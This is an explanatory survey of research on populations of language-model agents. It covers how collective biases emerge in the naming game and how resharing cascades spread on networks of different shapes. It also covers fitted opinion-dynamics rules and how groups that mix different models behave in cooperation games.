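Agents often deal with one partner at a time and never see the whole group. Researchers study this with the *naming game*, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a word and try to match. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play it. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the agent's last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 still settled on a shared word, and with three of the four models they did so within 15 rounds.

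When the only words available were Q and M, agents with no memory chose each about half the time, but the groups settled on one more often than the other. This is a *collective bias*, a group's preference for one outcome that its members do not show individually, or show less strongly.

Llama 3.1 70B's answers show how such a bias can arise. After its first interaction, the model almost always kept a word that had matched its partner's and switched after a mismatch, whichever of the two words it had used. It began to treat the words differently at its third choice. The table gives the probability that it chose its latest partner's word at that point.

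| Result of the first two interactions | If the partner's latest word was M | If the partner's latest word was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, then mismatch | 85% | 45% |
| Mismatch, then match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Match, then mismatch | 94% | 84% |
| Match, then match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The histories in each row are identical except that Q and M are swapped, so an agent with no preference would have the same probability in both columns. M has an advantage in every row, and it is by far the largest after two mismatches. Averaged over the likely histories, the probability of choosing M rose from 51% at the first choice to 56% at the third. Agents then met more partners who said M, which made them even more likely to say it themselves.

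Researchers could find this preference by testing a single agent, but only if they gave it the histories that arise in a group. Testing with an empty memory would not have revealed it.

### Measuring every possible memory

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured these responses completely. With two words, each interaction has four possible results. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can therefore have

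$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 = 1{,}365$$

different memories. For each one, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and recorded the probability of each word at the point where its answer begins. The resulting table of probabilities is the agent's *policy*. A simulation can look up each choice in this table instead of running the language model, which makes groups of many thousands affordable.

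They extracted policies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) for eleven word pairs such as "her" and "his". These models are now old, but the method does not depend on them.

The tables agreed well with the models' actual answers. In an earlier version of the study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had Phi-4 answer 1,000 times for each of 64 memories. The answer frequencies differed significantly from the table in four cases, and chance alone would produce about three. Groups of real models also developed much the same collective biases as the simulated groups.

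For very large groups, the policy leads to a mean-field prediction. Let $x_k$ be the fraction of agents that have memory $k$. If an agent with memory $i$ meets one with memory $j$, let $P_k(i, j)$ be its chance of ending up with memory $k$. The *rate equation* for the fraction is then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i, j)\, x_i x_j - x_k.$$

The sum counts the agents that have memory $k$ after a meeting, and the last term subtracts those that had it before. The policy gives all the probabilities, so nothing else about the group needs to be measured.

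A simpler example shows how a group can reject the word its members individually prefer. Suppose each agent remembers only the last word it heard. Before it has heard any word, it says A 60% of the time. After hearing B it always says B, but after hearing A it says A only 90% of the time. In a large group, the share of agents that hear A is 60% in the first round, 54% in the second and about 49% in the third, and it keeps falling towards zero. The group settles on B because agents repeat B more reliably than A.

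### How interaction changes a preference

In groups of 24, interaction amplified some of the models' preferences, created others and reversed a few. Llama agents initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" even more consistently. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African". Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when they had no memory, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In the classic naming game, agents have a fixed bias that doesn't depend on memory, and interaction can only amplify it.

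Models whose single agents give similar first answers can still produce groups that reach different outcomes. The pair "her" and "his" shows this most clearly. Single agents from all four models chose between the two words in nearly the same way, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

The rate equation can help explain this. If nearly everyone says "her", the use of "his" by a few agents may die out or spread. It dies out if a number called an *eigenvalue* is negative and spreads if it is positive, and the size of the eigenvalue determines how fast. For this pair, both words have negative eigenvalues in all four models, so a large group that had fully agreed on either word would keep it. The models differ in which word their groups reach from empty memories.

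Groups do not always converge on the more stable outcome. In GPT-4o, dissent dies out faster around "her" (−0.77) than around "his" (−0.62), but the groups still converge on "his". To predict which outcome a group will reach, researchers have to follow the rate equation from the group's actual starting point.

The equation also explains why some groups never agree. For "less" and "more", both eigenvalues are positive in Llama, so dissent grows when a group is close to agreeing on either word. As predicted, large Llama groups kept using both.

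### Why larger groups become more predictable

GPT-4o groups settled on "African" over "White" in 60% of simulations with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and essentially all with 1,000. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome, because the winning word quickly fills most agents' memories. In a large group, early luck in some pairs cancels out luck in others, so even a slight tendency in the agents' responses has time to determine the outcome.

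Ordinary voting has a similar effect. If each voter independently chooses M with 56% probability, M wins a majority in 59% of groups of three, but in more than 99.9% of groups of 1,001. The naming game adds feedback to this averaging, because each choice also influences later ones.

Two agents are enough to make the outcome certain for Llama with "short" and "tall", but Qwen with "Black" and "White" needs around 10,000. Below the required size, the mean-field prediction can identify the favoured word but not how often it will win. An operator can estimate how often by simulating the actual number of agents from the policy table. Testing a smaller group instead could be misleading, as Llama's reversal at six agents shows.

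The naming game gives agents different information from the experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, which may explain why larger groups had more difficulty agreeing in theirs. When every agent sees everyone's opinion, as in their experiment, the prompt gets longer as the group grows, and the model may respond to it differently. In the naming game, the prompt never contains more than five interactions, so the policy is the same in a group of ten as in a group of 10,000. An operator who plans to enlarge a group therefore needs to know whether this will change what each agent sees.

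### What the forecasts assume

All these forecasts assume that the agents are identical and that any agent can see or meet any other. Groups that mix different models may behave differently, and response functions that work in a fully connected group can fail on a network where agents see only their own contacts.

Limiting the choice to two words keeps the measurement manageable. With ten words, each interaction would have 100 possible results, and a memory of up to five interactions would have about ten billion states. Even with two words, a memory of up to ten interactions would have about 1.4 million states. Many deployed agents have far longer memories and can do much more than choose a word, so nobody could measure their policies completely this way. Researchers would have to find a short summary of an agent's history that still predicts its response, as the average opinion $m$ does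 for agents without memory.

Flint and colleagues also tested a version of the game in which agents could briefly justify their choices. Groups still developed collective biases, which again grew stronger as group size increased. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

Most of these measurements also leave out reasoning before the answer. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in models that offer it, and Flint and colleagues required the answer before the explanation. Reasoning can change a model's move even when the prompt stays the same, as the DeepSeek model's games against tit-for-tat showed. For agents that reason first, researchers would have to sample many complete answers to each prompt, which takes much more computation than reading a single probability.

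## Predicting what spreads through a network of agents

The forecasts for fully connected groups work because every agent faces much the same situation. On a social network, one agent may follow three accounts and another 150, and each sees only what its own contacts do. To forecast what spreads there, researchers have to know whether an agent's response depends on how many contacts it has.

Baumann and Starnini tested this with their resharing accounts. Each account reads a post and how many of the accounts it follows support it, then answers YES or NO. All the accounts ran on the same Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They placed 1,000 accounts on three kinds of network. Two were random, with an average of two contacts per account in one and five in the other. The third was a hub network, where most accounts had three to five contacts but the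 best connected had up to 155.

Each cascade began with a random set of accounts that had already shared the post. Every other account decided whether to share it whenever the number of its contacts who had shared went up. An account that answered NO decided again if another contact shared, but sharing was permanent. The cascade ended after a round with no new sharers.

### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

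The response function here is

$$f(m,k) = P(\text{YES} \mid m \text{ of } k \text{ contacts have shared}),$$

which the researchers measured separately for each post. If only the fraction of contacts mattered, an account would respond to 2 sharers out of 10 just as it does to 20 out of 100. In fact, the chance of sharing was at most 1% in the first case and between 20% and 94% in the second, depending on the post.

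An account with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had. An account with 152 contacts needed roughly 12 to 18, a larger number but a much smaller fraction. Neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction of contacts explains these responses, though classic theories of social contagion assume that people respond to one or the other.

The content of the post mattered most when an account had few contacts and only one had shared.

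| Post | Chance of sharing, 1 of 2 contacts | Chance of sharing, 1 of 3 contacts | Fraction needed with 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 29% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | 34% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 32% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 28% |

The last column shows the fraction of contacts at which sharing became more likely than not. This fraction hardly differs between posts, so a test on well-connected accounts would have missed most of the effect of content. Among accounts with two contacts, changing "limited" to "stopped" cut the chance of sharing from 41% to 4%.

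### From single answers to a cascade

Turning these probabilities into a forecast takes two steps. The first allows for repeated chances. An account with three sharing contacts has had three opportunities to say YES, so the probability that it has shared by then is

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} \left[1 - f(j,k)\right].$$

If the account's chances of sharing are 10%, 30% and 60% at the three decisions, the probability that it has shared by the third is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.4$, or about 75%.

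The second step works out how far sharing spreads. Suppose everyone has four contacts and shares as soon as two of them have. Let $\rho_0$ be the fraction of accounts that start with the post, and $q$ the chance that a contact ends up sharing it independently of the account that follows it. That contact either started with the post or has at least two sharers among its three other contacts, so

$$q = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0)(3q^2 - 2q^3).$$

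The cascade stops at the smallest solution. If 10% of accounts start with the post, $q$ is about 0.17 and the post reaches 22% of the network. If 12% do, the only solution is $q = 1$, and the post reaches everyone. The *tipping point* in this example is a starting share of one-ninth, or about 11%.

The full calculation replaces the rule of two with the measured $F(m,k)$ and averages over accounts with different numbers of contacts. Well-connected accounts get more weight in the equation for $q$, because a randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to one of them. The table gives the predicted tipping points. Baumann and Starnini define a tipping point as the smallest starting share at which a cascade reaches half the network.

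| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | above 30%, if any | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

In simulations that queried the language model for every decision, the tipping points were close to the predictions, ranging from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser random network and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the hub network. Baumann and Starnini expected this because accounts without memory could respond only to the post, $m$ and $k$, and the measurement covered all three. But the post about the police and the one about limiting migration both spread slightly earlier than predicted, and it is unclear why.

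The gun-rights post spread differently from the others because a single sharer was often enough to persuade an account with few contacts. On the sparse network, each new sharer triggered an average of 0.79 further shares on its own, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. An average above 1 would make a post spread widely from even a tiny start, but at 0.79, 1.6% of accounts sharing it at the start was enough for it to reach about 73% of the network.

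### Why an average response misleads

Measuring every combination of $m$ and $k$ takes a lot of work, so a single average curve for all accounts would be convenient. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging the responses at each fraction of sharing contacts, giving every number of contacts equal weight. Accounts with ten or more contacts made up only 11% of the hub network but 94% of the average. These accounts share when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared, so the average curve made everyone too easy to persuade. It predicted a tipping point of 1% or less, compared with between 4% and 13% from the full measurement.

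That is an unfavourable way to average. Across the twelve combinations of post and network, its predictions of reach were off by an average of 14% of accounts. The error fell to 9% when the researchers weighted each response by how many accounts it applied to, and to 7.6% when they weighted it by how often links led to such accounts. But both corrections made the forecast worse in three combinations.

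Averaging can also underestimate spread. For the gun-rights post on the sparse network, the simple average gave a 45% chance of sharing when a third of an account's contacts had shared. The measured chance when one of three contacts had shared was 82%, so the average failed to predict the large cascade.

The researchers did no better when they applied the response curve for accounts with 155 contacts to every account. When they matched the fraction of sharers, every post took over every network, even from the smallest start they tried, 0.5%, but the posts hardly spread at all when they matched the number of sharers instead. A majority force measured in a large, fully connected group could give similarly wrong predictions for a network where most agents have few contacts.

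No single correction factor would fix this error, because it differed by a factor of about two between posts with the same overall strength of dependence on the number of contacts. Such posts can show that dependence at different values of $m$ and $k$, and a cascade passes through only some of those values.

### Hubs and lasting ties

A network can change the outcome even when each agent's response stays the same. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the policies measured in the naming game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. These policies don't depend on how many partners an agent has.

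In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word usually won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Its large, fully connected groups always settled on "she" over "he", but when each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000.

Fixed partners also let some groups reach agreements they otherwise could not. Fully connected Llama groups never settled on "young" or "old", but groups with four fixed partners per agent always settled on one of them. The agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the partners before every interaction. Neighbours with lasting ties can become alike, and a mean-field prediction doesn't account for this because it assumes partners are drawn at random. To forecast such a group, researchers would have to simulate the measured policy on the actual network.

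An agent's position in the network matters most when someone wants to overturn an established convention. Passaro and colleagues added agents that always used the losing word. On a network with strong hubs, the median share of these agents needed to convert everyone else was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. A test of a fully connected group cannot reveal this weakness, because all its positions are equivalent.

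### Fitting a rule to whole groups

The resharing accounts saw only a count, but many agents read what others write and can change their minds more than once. *Physics of Agents* studied agents that could do both. It ran about 10,000 communities, nearly all with 32 agents, and looked for a rule that would reproduce how the agents' opinions changed.

Each agent chose between two answers to a competition mathematics problem, or agreed or disagreed with a political statement such as "Billionaires should not exist in a just society". Each agent's prompt contained the worked solution to a different problem (for mathematics) or a profile of a person (for politics). For eight rounds, the agents then exchanged two-sentence messages that gave the sender's answer and a reason for it. The prompt sorted incoming messages into those from sources the agent tended to agree with (friendly ties) and those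 from sources it tended to disagree with (unfriendly ties).

The fitted rule gives the probability that an agent chooses the first answer in the next round:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aF + bU + g)}}.$$

Here $F$ is the number of friendly contacts who currently favour that answer minus the number who oppose it, and $U$ is the same for unfriendly contacts. The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each kind of contact influences the agent, and $g$ is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimated from the persona and the question. This is a version of the *Ising model* of magnets, which is the source of the majority-force curve.

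Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 0.2$ and $g = -0.5$, so the agent leans slightly against the first answer. If two friendly contacts favour it and one unfriendly contact opposes it, the sum is $2 - 0.2 - 0.5 = 1.3$, and the agent has a 79% chance of choosing it.

The researchers set the weights by finding the values that made the observed changes most probable. The table gives the results for each model.

| Model | Friendly, mathematics | Unfriendly, mathematics | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
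|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

A negative weight means agents move away from what an unfriendly contact favours. Only GPT-4o mini agents clearly did this, and only on politics. In most other cases, unfriendly contacts were mildly persuasive. Two opposing camps can last only if they push each other away strongly enough, which helps explain why most communities moved towards consensus.

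### How well the fitted rule predicts

Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so predicting no change in the next round is usually right. The researchers therefore used *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to the agents that switched to each answer and those that stayed with it. Predicting no change scores 50% on this measure.

The rule scored between 75% and 86% when it predicted one round ahead on new questions. Predicting a whole run from the opening opinions is harder because errors build up. The next table compares the rule's scores on that task, for new questions and new random networks, with those of a simpler rule in which every agent follows the average opinion of the whole group.

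| Model | Politics, fitted rule | Politics, group average | Mathematics, fitted rule | Mathematics, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 77.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 66.8% | 65.8% | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69.2% | 65.5% | 64.2% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 57.4% | 60.8% | 60.5% |

Knowing which agents were connected to which greatly improved predictions for GPT-4o mini, but it added almost nothing over a whole run for Gemma, or for Llama on mathematics.

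The rule also carried over to other kinds of network. The researchers fitted it to GPT-4o mini on random networks, then applied it to grids and to networks with a more regular structure. It scored between 85% and 98% when predicting one round ahead, and between 60% and 89% over whole runs.

Part of what remains may be unpredictable, because the group often ended differently when the researchers repeated a run with the same agents, question and network. The rule was better at predicting how often each type of outcome, such as a lasting majority or a split, would occur. Its average error was about 3 percentage points on mathematics and 5 on politics.

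### Better mathematics and a political drift

In all four models, majorities switched from the wrong mathematical answer to the right one more often than the reverse. To find out why, the researchers gave correct and incorrect contacts separate weights. Correct friendly contacts had more influence than incorrect ones in every model. For GPT-4o mini, the weights were 2.29 and 1.98, before adding the influence that all contacts share.

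This does not prove that agents recognise a better argument. An agent that already leans towards the right answer will move more readily towards correct contacts, and the estimate of its leaning may be too crude to account for that. The prompt also asked for a gut answer without working, so the messages may have supplied reasoning that the agents could have done alone. Llama's communities also moved away from one of the two answer options, with the share favouring it falling from 39% to 16%, although it was correct half the time.

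Three of the four models drifted to the right on politics. The share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o mini, while Llama's stayed near 53%. An operator who checked only the opening opinions would have seen that GPT-4o mini started left-leaning but missed its shift to the right. The comparison used only twelve statements, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, so the drift might not extend to other issues.

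### Measuring single agents or fitting groups

Measuring $f(m,k)$ requires many queries and control over everything the agent sees, but researchers can do it without a group of agents. They can then forecast the cascade on any network, provided their measurements cover the numbers of contacts its agents have. Fitting requires records of how groups behaved. A fitted model can account for influences that nobody measured separately, such as the wording of messages, but it combines them into a few weights.

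Neither method predicts the behaviour of an untested model. GPT-4o mini's weight for friendly contacts on politics is three times Gemma's, so using one model's weights for another would be risky. A researcher can measure a new model by querying one agent, whereas fitting would require running new communities.

The fitted rule also assumes that every contact of the same kind adds the same amount. If non-sharers count as opponents, the difference between supporters and opponents is −6 when 2 of 10 contacts have shared a post and −60 when 20 of 100 have. With a positive weight, the rule would make sharing less likely in the second case, but the Mistral accounts were far more likely to share. The comparison is imperfect, because a contact who hasn't shared a post may not oppose it. Still, agents in *Physics of Agents* averaged only about 3.5 contacts on the random networks, so the rule's success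 there is weak evidence that it would work on a network with large hubs.

Both methods produce numbers that researchers could use to compare models under identical conditions. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) proposes using such fitted values as fingerprints of collective behaviour. In its experiments, which placed agents on a square grid, the models' own biases far outweighed the influence of neighbours. *Physics of Agents* found strong influence from friendly contacts, but it selected questions on which the agents' answers varied, so strong biases would have been less likely to appear. A fingerprint therefore depends on the questions and the prompt as well as the model.

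An intermediate method is to change what a single agent sees and measure how far its opinion moves. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* reports that this measure distinguishes models and stays stable when the prompt is paraphrased. A control suggested that it measures how strongly a model responds to evidence from any source, not just from other agents. The same could be true of the weights and $f(m,k)$. They are useful summaries of how a model responds, but they don't show what it expects of others or whether it represents them as having minds.

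### Memory, conversation and stronger models

The formula for repeated chances would be unreliable if agents remembered their earlier decisions. An account with a 30% chance of sharing at each of three decisions ends up sharing 66% of the time if the decisions are independent, but only 30% of the time if it always repeats its first answer. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding detail to the measured response in stages until forecasts match full simulations. The first stage adds a separate curve for each persona, the second adds a policy that depends on the agent's history, and each stage requires more queries.

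When agents converse openly, the content of their messages matters as well as the number. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight models a peer's opposing answer and explanation on tasks such as detecting sarcasm. The models often abandoned their first answer. Those that had answered most consistently on their own tended to be easier to sway, so an operator could not assume that a confident agent would resist a bad argument.

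Laustsen and colleagues found that some models became more committed to their answer after reading the opposing one. This happened in about 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task. By contrast, *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* reports that no frontier model it tested spontaneously moved away from a peer's view, and concludes that groups of such models will not polarise by default. The two studies used different models and measures, so both results may be right. If some models do become more committed when they read opposing answers, a response function that only allows agents to move towards their contacts could not represent this.

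The effect of stronger models on the cascades is less certain. The fitted rule still scored about 80% one round ahead in a community of 64 agents running GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it is not limited to small models, but these agents also had to answer without reasoning first. The only evidence for $f(m,k)$ comes from the small Mistral model. In some newer models, the majority force barely changes with group size, which suggests that their response might depend less on the number of contacts. Comparing 2 of 10 with 20 of 100 in a newer model would take only 400 queries per post at the same precision.

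## Groups that mix different models

A response function measured on one model can help predict what a group of its copies will do. But agents from different companies will often run on different models. A good result in *self-play*, where every player is a copy of the same model, does not show how that model will act in a group with other models.

Suppose one agent always pays 2 units into a shared pool each round, while another pays 2 in the first round and then matches the average that the other players paid in the previous round. In a group of six copies of either agent, everyone pays 2 every round, so self-play cannot distinguish the fixed habit from the response to partners. The difference appears when either agent is grouped with five partners who pay nothing, because the first agent keeps paying and the second stops after one round.

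People adjust to their partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. The open-source models in that study did not reproduce this drop. One of them, Phi, came fairly close to the human rate with a fixed partner, so testing only that condition would have made it seem like a good substitute for people.

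### A game with a turning point

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, looked for the same difference with a ten-round version of the collective risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each. In every round, each player privately contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool, and then everyone sees all the contributions. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability $p$. A player who has contributed $x$ units in total can therefore expect

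$$u = \begin{cases} 40 - x & \text{if the pool reaches 120,} \\ (1-p)(40 - x) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player can expect $40(1-p)$ units at a risk of $p$, which is 36 at a risk of 10% and 4 at a risk of 90%. The two plans have the same expected payoff at a risk of 50%. A group earns the most on average by contributing nothing when the risk is lower than that, and by contributing exactly 120 units when it is higher.

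Contributing nothing is a Nash equilibrium at any risk below 100%, because no player can reach the target alone. The equal split is an equilibrium only when the risk is 50% or more. At 90%, for example, a player who contributes nothing gives up a certain 20 units for an expected 4.

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and versions of Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B that do not reason before answering. They had copies of the same model play each other in 1,450 games, had one model play with five scripted partners in 1,000, and mixed two models in the other 1,500.

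### The same contribution at almost any risk

The table shows how much the average player contributed in self-play. The last two columns cover eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%.

| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
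| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

Four models contributed close to the equal share at every risk level above zero. Grok contributed far more, and its increase between 10% and 90% risk largely disappeared when the researchers repeated the games. In the original experiment, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

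A very cautious player might reasonably contribute at 10% risk, preferring a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. At zero risk, caution can't justify contributing, because it only costs the player money, but four of the five models still contributed. GPT-5.6 Luna was the exception, though it responded only to whether there was a risk, not to how large the risk was.

The prompt could have encouraged this, because it stated that the group "must" reach the target and gave the player no goal of its own. Neutral wording changed little, but adding a sentence that told players only their own cash mattered cut contributions at zero risk to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen. Grok still contributed 36.7 units. With the same sentence added, Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from a low contribution at 10% risk (7.7 units)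 to the equal share at 90%.

In separate calls, the researchers asked one player in each game whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target paid more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude was right every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. These three models' answers changed with the risk, yet the same players contributed an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. This resembles the belief-action gap, but a cautious player could also give these answers and still contribute.

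### Partners who follow a script

A model's best response is to contribute nothing if its five partners never contribute, because the target is then out of reach, or if they each always contribute 4, because they then reach it without help. No model did that in any of the 500 games with such partners. Across all 1,000 scripted games, which also included partners who contributed the equal share, the models played perfectly in 186. In all 186, the best total contribution was 20 units, the amount the models usually contributed.

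A model that doesn't know its partners follow a script may reasonably contribute early to see how they react. Contributions made after the target is safe or out of reach are better evidence of a habit of contributing, because they can't affect whether the group reaches the target. At that stage, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing, and Claude and Gemini contributed at most 1.1 units per game on average. Qwen contributed 8 to 12 units and Grok 11 to 16. Some of these late contributions may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt listed every contribution but not the running total.

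Most of the models did respond to their partners, so the paper's title overstates the case. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 20.0 units when its partners contributed the equal share and 4.5 when they always contributed 4. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5%, even counting its combined effect with partner type. For a perfect player, risk would have explained half of the variation. Qwen responded in the wrong direction, contributing 29.9 units when its partners contributed nothing and 18.1 when they contributed the equal share.

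### How one missing payment sinks a group

Suppose all six players contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds. The pool then holds

$$6 \times 2 \times 9 = 108$$

units, and six more payments of 2 would bring it to exactly 120. If one player pays nothing in the last round, it ends at 118. At 90% risk, each of the other five players can now expect 2 units instead of 20. The player who held back can expect 2.2, so saving 2 units has cost that player 17.8.

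When the pool stood at 108 before the last round, Qwen paid nothing in 92% of its decisions, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

This is hard to predict from Qwen's average contribution in self-play, about 18 units, but easier to predict from its contributions in each round, because 95% of its players contributed nothing in the last one. Even a detailed test can predict poorly, though. When Qwen played with five scripted partners that always contributed 2 units, almost exactly as Gemini does, its group succeeded in 3 of 50 games, a far lower rate than with real Gemini players. The reason is unclear, but position may matter, since Qwen always had the first seat in the scripted games and not in the mixed ones.

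Groups that contribute more than they need can still succeed when one player contributes too little. Claude's groups usually collected a few units more than they needed, and five Claude players with one Qwen player succeeded in all 30 games. Five Qwen players who contribute 18 units each provide only 90, so the sixth player has to contribute at least 30 for the group to succeed. These groups succeeded in 25 of 30 games when the sixth player was Grok, and in 7 when it was Claude. Grok's extra contributions, which were wasted when it played only with copies of itself, helped these mixed groups succeed. But Grok kept less as a result, because players who contribute less always keep more than the rest of their group. When Grok shared a group with GPT-5.6 Luna, it earned 14.5 units less per player than Luna did.

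Self-play can also make a responsive model look worse than it is. GPT-5.6 Luna skipped its last contribution 2% of the time when the group needed it, but 53% of the time when the usual 2 units from each other player would have been enough. Skipping is sensible for a single player in that position, but it is risky when all six players are copies that count on one another. When GPT-5.6 Luna's groups entered the last round slightly ahead of schedule, they reached the target in 27% of games, compared with 92% when they were exactly on schedule. Groups that mixed it with Gemini succeeded in 91% of games, compared with 78% for groups made up only of GPT-5.6 Luna.

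### Why the winning model changes with population size

Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens if agents copy the model of a more successful agent, using the same imitation rule as Willis and colleagues. The agents always played in groups of six, but the size of the whole population varied. In a population of six, Qwen did best at all three risk levels tested. In a population of 30, Gemini took over almost completely at 50% and 90% risk.

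Payoffs from the mixed games at 90% risk show why. Take one Qwen agent in a population where all the others run on Gemini. In the group they share, the Qwen agent earns 9.52 units on average and each Gemini agent 9.16. If that group is the whole population, Qwen is ahead and tends to spread, although everyone would have earned 20 without it. In a population of 30 with random groups, a Gemini agent meets the Qwen agent in only 5 of 29 cases and earns 20 in the rest, for an average of

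$$\tfrac{5}{29} \times 9.16 + \tfrac{24}{29} \times 20 \approx 18.1.$$

Qwen's 9.52 now looks poor. Adding one agent is enough to reverse the order, because the Gemini average is already about 11.0 in a population of seven. In the full simulation, the order reverses at seven agents for 90% risk and at eight for 50%. At 10% risk, Qwen wins in both populations because agents lose little by missing the target.

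In the smallest population, imitation harmed everyone. At 90% risk, the models that imitation favoured reached the target in 47% of games, while a model picked at random would have reached it in 76%. Willis and colleagues found that larger groups did worse, but this doesn't conflict with the result here because they increased the size of the groups, not the population.

The winner can change with the set of available models. Without Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna wins the larger population at 50% and 90% risk. The result also depends on how many Qwen players skip the last-round payment, a share that ranged from 41% to 100% under different prompts.

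### Other mixed groups

Cooperation can also break down because models adapt to a partner that defects. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired models of different sizes in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models always cooperated with their own copies and with one another. Every pairing with the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, fell into mutual defection because it defected and the larger models responded by defecting too. Both patterns were less consistent when the models reasoned step by step.

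Mixed groups do not always do worse than groups of copies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with its own copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok player scored between the two, although the evidence is preliminary. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), Mistral agents always cooperated in networks of their own copies and did so 94% to 100% of the time in mixed networks, so self-play predicted their behaviour well. Gemma 3 agents cooperated 44% to 81% of the time in the same mixed networks, depending on the network's shape.

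Rules designed to support cooperation may also work less well among different models. *CoopEval* (2026) tested every match-up of its models and found that every model always defected in unmodified social dilemmas. Several added rules should in theory make cooperation worthwhile, but their effectiveness varied greatly in mixed populations. For example, repeating the game sustained less cooperation when the partners were different models.

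Mixed groups may also include people. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of people and pairs of models develop shared shorthand as they describe things to each other, but pairs of one person and one model do not. Instructing GPT-5 to write more like a person made its messages shorter and the mixed pairs more accurate, but people still rated human partners more highly.

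### Telling an agent who its partner is

An agent can also change its behaviour based only on what it is told about a partner. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025), 28 models played a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The prompt described the opponents as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you". Among the 21 models that clearly distinguished between people and AIs, the median guess was 20 against people and 0 against AIs. Older and smaller models mostly ignored the description. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, typically guessed 50 against every type of opponent.

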